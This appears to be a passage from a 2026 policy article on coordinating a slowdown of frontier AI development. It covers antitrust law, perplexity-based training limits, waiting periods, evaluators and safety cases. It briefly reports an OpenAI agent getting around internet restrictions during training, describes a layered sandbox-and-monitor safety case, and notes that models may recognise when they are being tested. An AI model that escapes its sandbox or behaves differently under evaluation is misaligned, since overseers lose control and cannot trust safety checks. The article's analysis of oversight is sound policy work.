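| Common auditor | each promised the auditor | considerable, though the rule of reason might apply |
| Law or regulation | the government requires it | none under antitrust law |

Customers and rival companies could sue, as well as the government. They bring most American antitrust cases and can ordinarily recover three times their loss. If customers proved that a joint pause had cost them $500 million, the developers would owe them $1.5 billion.

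*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests several remedies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could extend it to restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, as long as they were temporary and open to review. Congress could also create an exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress by reissuing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The commission's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, voted against withdrawing them.

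Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, which is called a business review. This would be slower than relying on a published guideline, but it would show whether the law or the companies' own reluctance is the obstacle. A narrow exemption is also easier to defend than a broad one. If the exemption covered only a 90-day pause after a named test result, officials could check whether companies kept to it, whereas a general permission to slow down "for safety" could protect an ordinary cartel.

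Some cooperation is already possible. The members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) pay for independent safety research and agreed in March 2025 to share safety information, though Felstead found few public details of how the agreement works. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. They tested only models already on sale, and Felstead thinks this may be because they feared the regulators.

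On a podcast in the summer of 2026, Altman said the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that neither shut out competitors nor looked like collusion, according to the Russian edition of Inc. In September, he wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before giving the public more assurance (The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). These statements are compatible because a company needs nobody's permission to hire auditors or publish its test results, and antitrust law is an obstacle only when it agrees with a rival to hold something back.

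### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised the idea of a collective slowdown. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. A few days earlier, Anthropic had called for an option to pause.

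Employees of the rival companies then published a joint letter on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. "Pacing the Frontier" said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Its main concern was AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

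More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

The signatories don't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, not to pause now. The letter contains no measure, limit or condition, so a company gave up nothing by signing it. It does show that the worry isn't limited to one chief executive. A government that took up the request would have to start with a way to verify a slowdown, which companies can't easily build for each other.

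The Institute for Progress examined the letter's reasoning in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. It found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but much less is understood about how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. The institute still favours some preparation, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand badly designed rules, such as a general ban on new data centres. It recommends using the US government's new AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

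### OpenAI's common limits

On November 22, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits that none would cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

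log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens in the test text

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Lower log-perplexity is better. At a log-perplexity of 0.69, the perplexity is 2, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The table shows the scores Pachocki gives and what he associates with each. The second column assumes he uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

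| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.23 | "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | further transformative abilities, which he can't predict |

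A developer can track perplexity throughout pretraining, so a limit on it could stop training before the model was finished. Most tests of dangerous abilities need a working model and look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Pachocki also expects that AI could make a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027. Such discoveries would show up as lower perplexity, whether people or machines made them.

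Pachocki's proposal sets no first limit and no date (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But he didn't define the milestone precisely or propose anyone to verify it (International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI added that the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*).

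### Comparing scores between companies

Perplexity scores from different developers aren't directly comparable, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose companies A and B test their models on the same 1,000-byte passage (roughly 1,000 letters and spaces), and the models predict it equally well, each with a total loss of 200.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
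| **Company A** | 250 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **Company B** | 300 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

If the limit were 0.70 per token, B would have to stop and A could continue, although neither model is better. This could happen in practice. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would bind Anthropic first. OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjusting the limit would be easy. They are right about the arithmetic, because both companies in the example have the same loss per byte.

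OpenAI's scores measure how well its models predict its own internal code. Even after adjusting for tokens, a company's model would score better if it had trained on more code, without being better at biology, and better still if it had trained on the test text itself. Developers would therefore need a common text that none of them had seen. Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. It uses OpenAI's way of dividing text, and with OpenAI's permission it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, as thezvi reports.

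Anthropic has not published a comparable score. Thezvi thinks it should, but suspects that securities law may prevent it until December 14, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

### What perplexity misses

Perplexity measures only pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously over that time, so a limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score might have held back almost none of the progress.

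Perplexity can also rank two models wrongly. On a quiz where every question has two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident has an average loss of 0.47. A model that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident has an average loss of 0.42. The less accurate model gets the better score because the other model's confident mistakes are penalized so heavily. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows more generally that if a model becomes more confident without a large enough gain in accuracy, its perplexity will look worse. This matters more when deciding whether a model has just crossed a threshold than when comparing models that differ greatly.

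A company could exploit such gaps. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this is possible but thinks most other measures are easier to manipulate.

Stein-Perlman's more serious objection is that researchers can keep discovering better training methods while respecting the limit, so AI might leap forward when the limit rises or a spy steals the methods. A limit on models would therefore need some limit on research too. Perplexity also can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach that floor, a small drop in perplexity could mean a large gain in ability, which makes it hard to choose later limits in advance.

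Perplexity is a reasonable warning sign, but it is a poor limit by itself. OpenAI wants to combine it with "other measurements", which would have to cover everything that happens after pretraining.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Waiting periods, such as Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, limit research more directly. Freedom Bunker reports that he would let a qualified agency extend the legally required wait. Anthropic may also lengthen its own wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

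The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it makes research *s* times as fast as the previous model did, and the company waits *W* days. In that time, its researchers do work that would have taken *W* ÷ *s* days with the new model. The successor is therefore late by:

delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Research speed with the new model | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
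|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

(The formula holds if building the successor takes longer than the wait.) METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, but this took more than a year and several models. The gain from any single model is probably closer to the top row than the bottom one, so the 14-day trial may delay Anthropic's next model by only a day or a few days.

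People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development lose little by agreeing to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. If they are wrong, the wait will automatically slow development more. It also gives people time to study the model first, and companies can still release it on schedule.

The rule is hard to check. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't see when the 14 days begin, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as forbidden capability research and which as exempt safety research. Even an honest company may find it hard to say when training ends, since it can keep improving a model for months. A dishonest one could describe a new model as a minor update.

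### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator with access to the company's records could settle many of these questions, for example by confirming a perplexity score, the date training finished or how researchers use a new model. This would shorten the time a company can race ahead without its rivals knowing, which in theory matters a great deal.

Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators since his September promise. METR had already begun reviewing Anthropic's research in August. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But thezvi notes that evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI still see less than employees do. Anthropic could also remove confidential material from METR's review.

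Readers of AI Futures Project's post on pacing pointed out that a company that admits evaluators voluntarily could cooperate while the findings were harmless, then restrict access once an audit threatened to slow its training. One contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right of entry and can arrive unannounced. Until AI evaluators have a similar right, their access will be least reliable when an audit could slow a company's training, which is when rivals most need to trust it.

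The evaluator's use of the information matters for competition law. An evaluator who tells the public whether OpenAI has kept its own promise raises little difficulty. An evaluator who also tells Anthropic to stop because OpenAI's model has failed a test looks much more like the common auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Evaluators who work at several companies must also avoid passing trade secrets between them.

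### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Altman said in September that OpenAI now writes one before any large round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal. He said older safety frameworks had focused on the release of finished models.

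For a training run, the argument might start with the claim that the agents will work without internet access. If they get around that barrier, a monitor will detect it within a minute. If the monitor fails, the agents still won't have passwords that work outside the test. Reviewers can then challenge each claim, but they should spend most of their time looking for single faults that could disable more than one protection. If each of the three protections has a 1% chance of failing and they fail independently, all three fail once in a million runs. If a software fault with a 1% chance of occurring can disable both the barrier and the monitor, the chance that all three fail rises to about one in 10,000.

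This approach holds back only the runs that a company can't justify, so it wastes less time than a fixed wait. But the company both writes and judges the argument. On September 20, six days after Altman's statement, one of OpenAI's agents got around internet restrictions during training. We don't know whether that run had a safety case, but the incident shows why someone outside the company should review such arguments. Pachocki has proposed that developers jointly set rules for attacking one another's safety cases. This would suit the Frontier Model Forum, since companies can criticise each other's reasoning without agreeing to delay anything.

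### "We will if they will"

A company that fears being the only one to wait can promise to wait if others do. Hassabis said much the same at Davos, and Anthropic's safety framework includes a version of this promise that depends on all comparable rivals having strong protections. OpenAI wrote on November 30 that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and called on every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

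Whether such promises work depends on their exact conditions. Suppose there are five companies. The table shows how many of the others must wait before each company will wait.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First case** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | all five wait |
| **Second case** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | only A waits |
| **Third case** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | all wait or none does |

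In the first case, company A waits unconditionally, which leads B to wait, then C, D and E. In the second, B sets a slightly stricter condition for waiting, and as a result nobody follows A. In the third, all five could wait if they started on the same day, but nobody will go first, and a single refusal frees the others from waiting. Anthropic's slowdown pledge of June 2026 depended on all its rivals joining in, and Tech Trenches objected that the company would therefore never have to honour it. The objection is fair, because the pledge set the strictest possible condition. A company that sincerely wanted others to join would name fewer rivals, such as only those within three months of its own best model.

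The first case also gives a reason to slow down alone. Anthropic's six-week postponement could have led other companies to slow down too, but only if at least one had already promised to follow.

Conditional promises only work if each company can tell whether the others have met its condition. AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by all the companies would let them slow down in small, matching steps. If one company cheated, its rivals would speed up again. That threat would deter cheating, but carrying it out would make everyone less safe.

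Antitrust law favours promises made to the public over promises made to competitors. Felstead discusses a clause in OpenAI's charter that commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without some agreement. A public promise to wait if others wait falls between a unilateral decision and an agreement. It may begin as one company's policy, but if rivals accept it and coordinate their release dates, a court could see an agreement.

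### Pacing by government order

About a week after the open letter, AI Futures Project published what it calls a tentative plan for government-required pacing. The plan would begin, if necessary, with a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computers only to serve customers. The government would then choose between two ways to slow development.

One way is to restrict how companies use their computing power. A company would have to use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from that research. A developer with 100,000 chips would therefore have at most 5,000 for making models more capable. The proposal requires publication because an official can't easily tell safety research from capability research. A company that used its 25,000 safety chips to improve its models would pay for all of the work but share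 the benefit with its competitors. The proposal would start with a safety share of about 5% to test whether this works.

The group's alternative is to require models to be at least nine months old before companies use them in AI research. This would slow development less at first than the computing shares would, but more as AI became better at research. Customers would also usually get a model before the company's researchers could use it for that purpose.

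The authors would eventually prefer a direct limit on risk. Several independent assessors would study each company's safety case and estimate the company's chance of causing a catastrophe. If the average estimate was above the limit, the company would have to reduce its risk or stop. As an illustration, the authors use a limit of about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of disaster would reach 40% in about 17 months. The authors admit that this is enormously high. They chose it because they fear a 75% chance of disaster if companies develop AI at full speed, and they doubt that America could do much better alone while staying ahead of China.

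A legal requirement avoids the antitrust problem, but the government has to enact it first. The authors say the government could impose pacing almost at once. One reader replied that no existing statute gives officials this power and that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another answered that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, and that the government had already restrained AI companies in 2026 without such a law. The first reader has the stronger argument about a lasting system, because although an emergency order can stop a model, inspectors, appeals and penalties take longer to set up.

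The authors also disagree about when to begin. Some would start now, while others think that would be neutral or only slightly helpful. They all favour aggressive pacing by the time companies would rather lose their human programmers than their AI, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

### The five requirements

The next table shows a rating of each proposal as it stands in early December 2026. "Partly" means the proposal describes the part but leaves an important piece of it undecided or easy to evade.

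| Proposal | Measure | Limit | Condition for passing | Check | Consequence | What it delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | no | no | no | no | no | nothing yet |
| OpenAI's common limits | partly | no | partly | no | no | all models past the limit |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | successors of all frontier models |
| 60 to 90 days by law | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | successors of all frontier models |
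| Embedded evaluators | no | no | no | partly | no | nothing by themselves |
| OpenAI's safety cases | partly | no | partly | no | no | only training it can't justify |
| Conditional promises | partly | partly | partly | no | partly | depends on the promise |
| Computing shares by law | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | all new frontier models |
| Risk limit by law | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | only work above the risk limit |

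The proposals that would delay only risky models depend most on judgement, while those with the clearest measures would also delay harmless ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, a 30-day wait for all ten adds up to 300 days of delay, only 30 of which hold back the dangerous model. Safety cases could spare the other nine, but only if reviewers can tell which model is dangerous, and they may not be able to when a model recognises that it is being tested. In that situation, a short wait for every frontier model would be a sensible precaution, with a longer one for any model whose developer can't make a convincing safety case.

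Companies could do much of this without a contract between them. Each could publish its loss per byte on a shared text, let evaluators confirm when training ended, and announce its own waiting period and the conditions for extending it. If they wanted to bind one another to a common limit, they should first ask the Justice Department for a business review. Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could help companies develop the standards they promised under the White House Accord.
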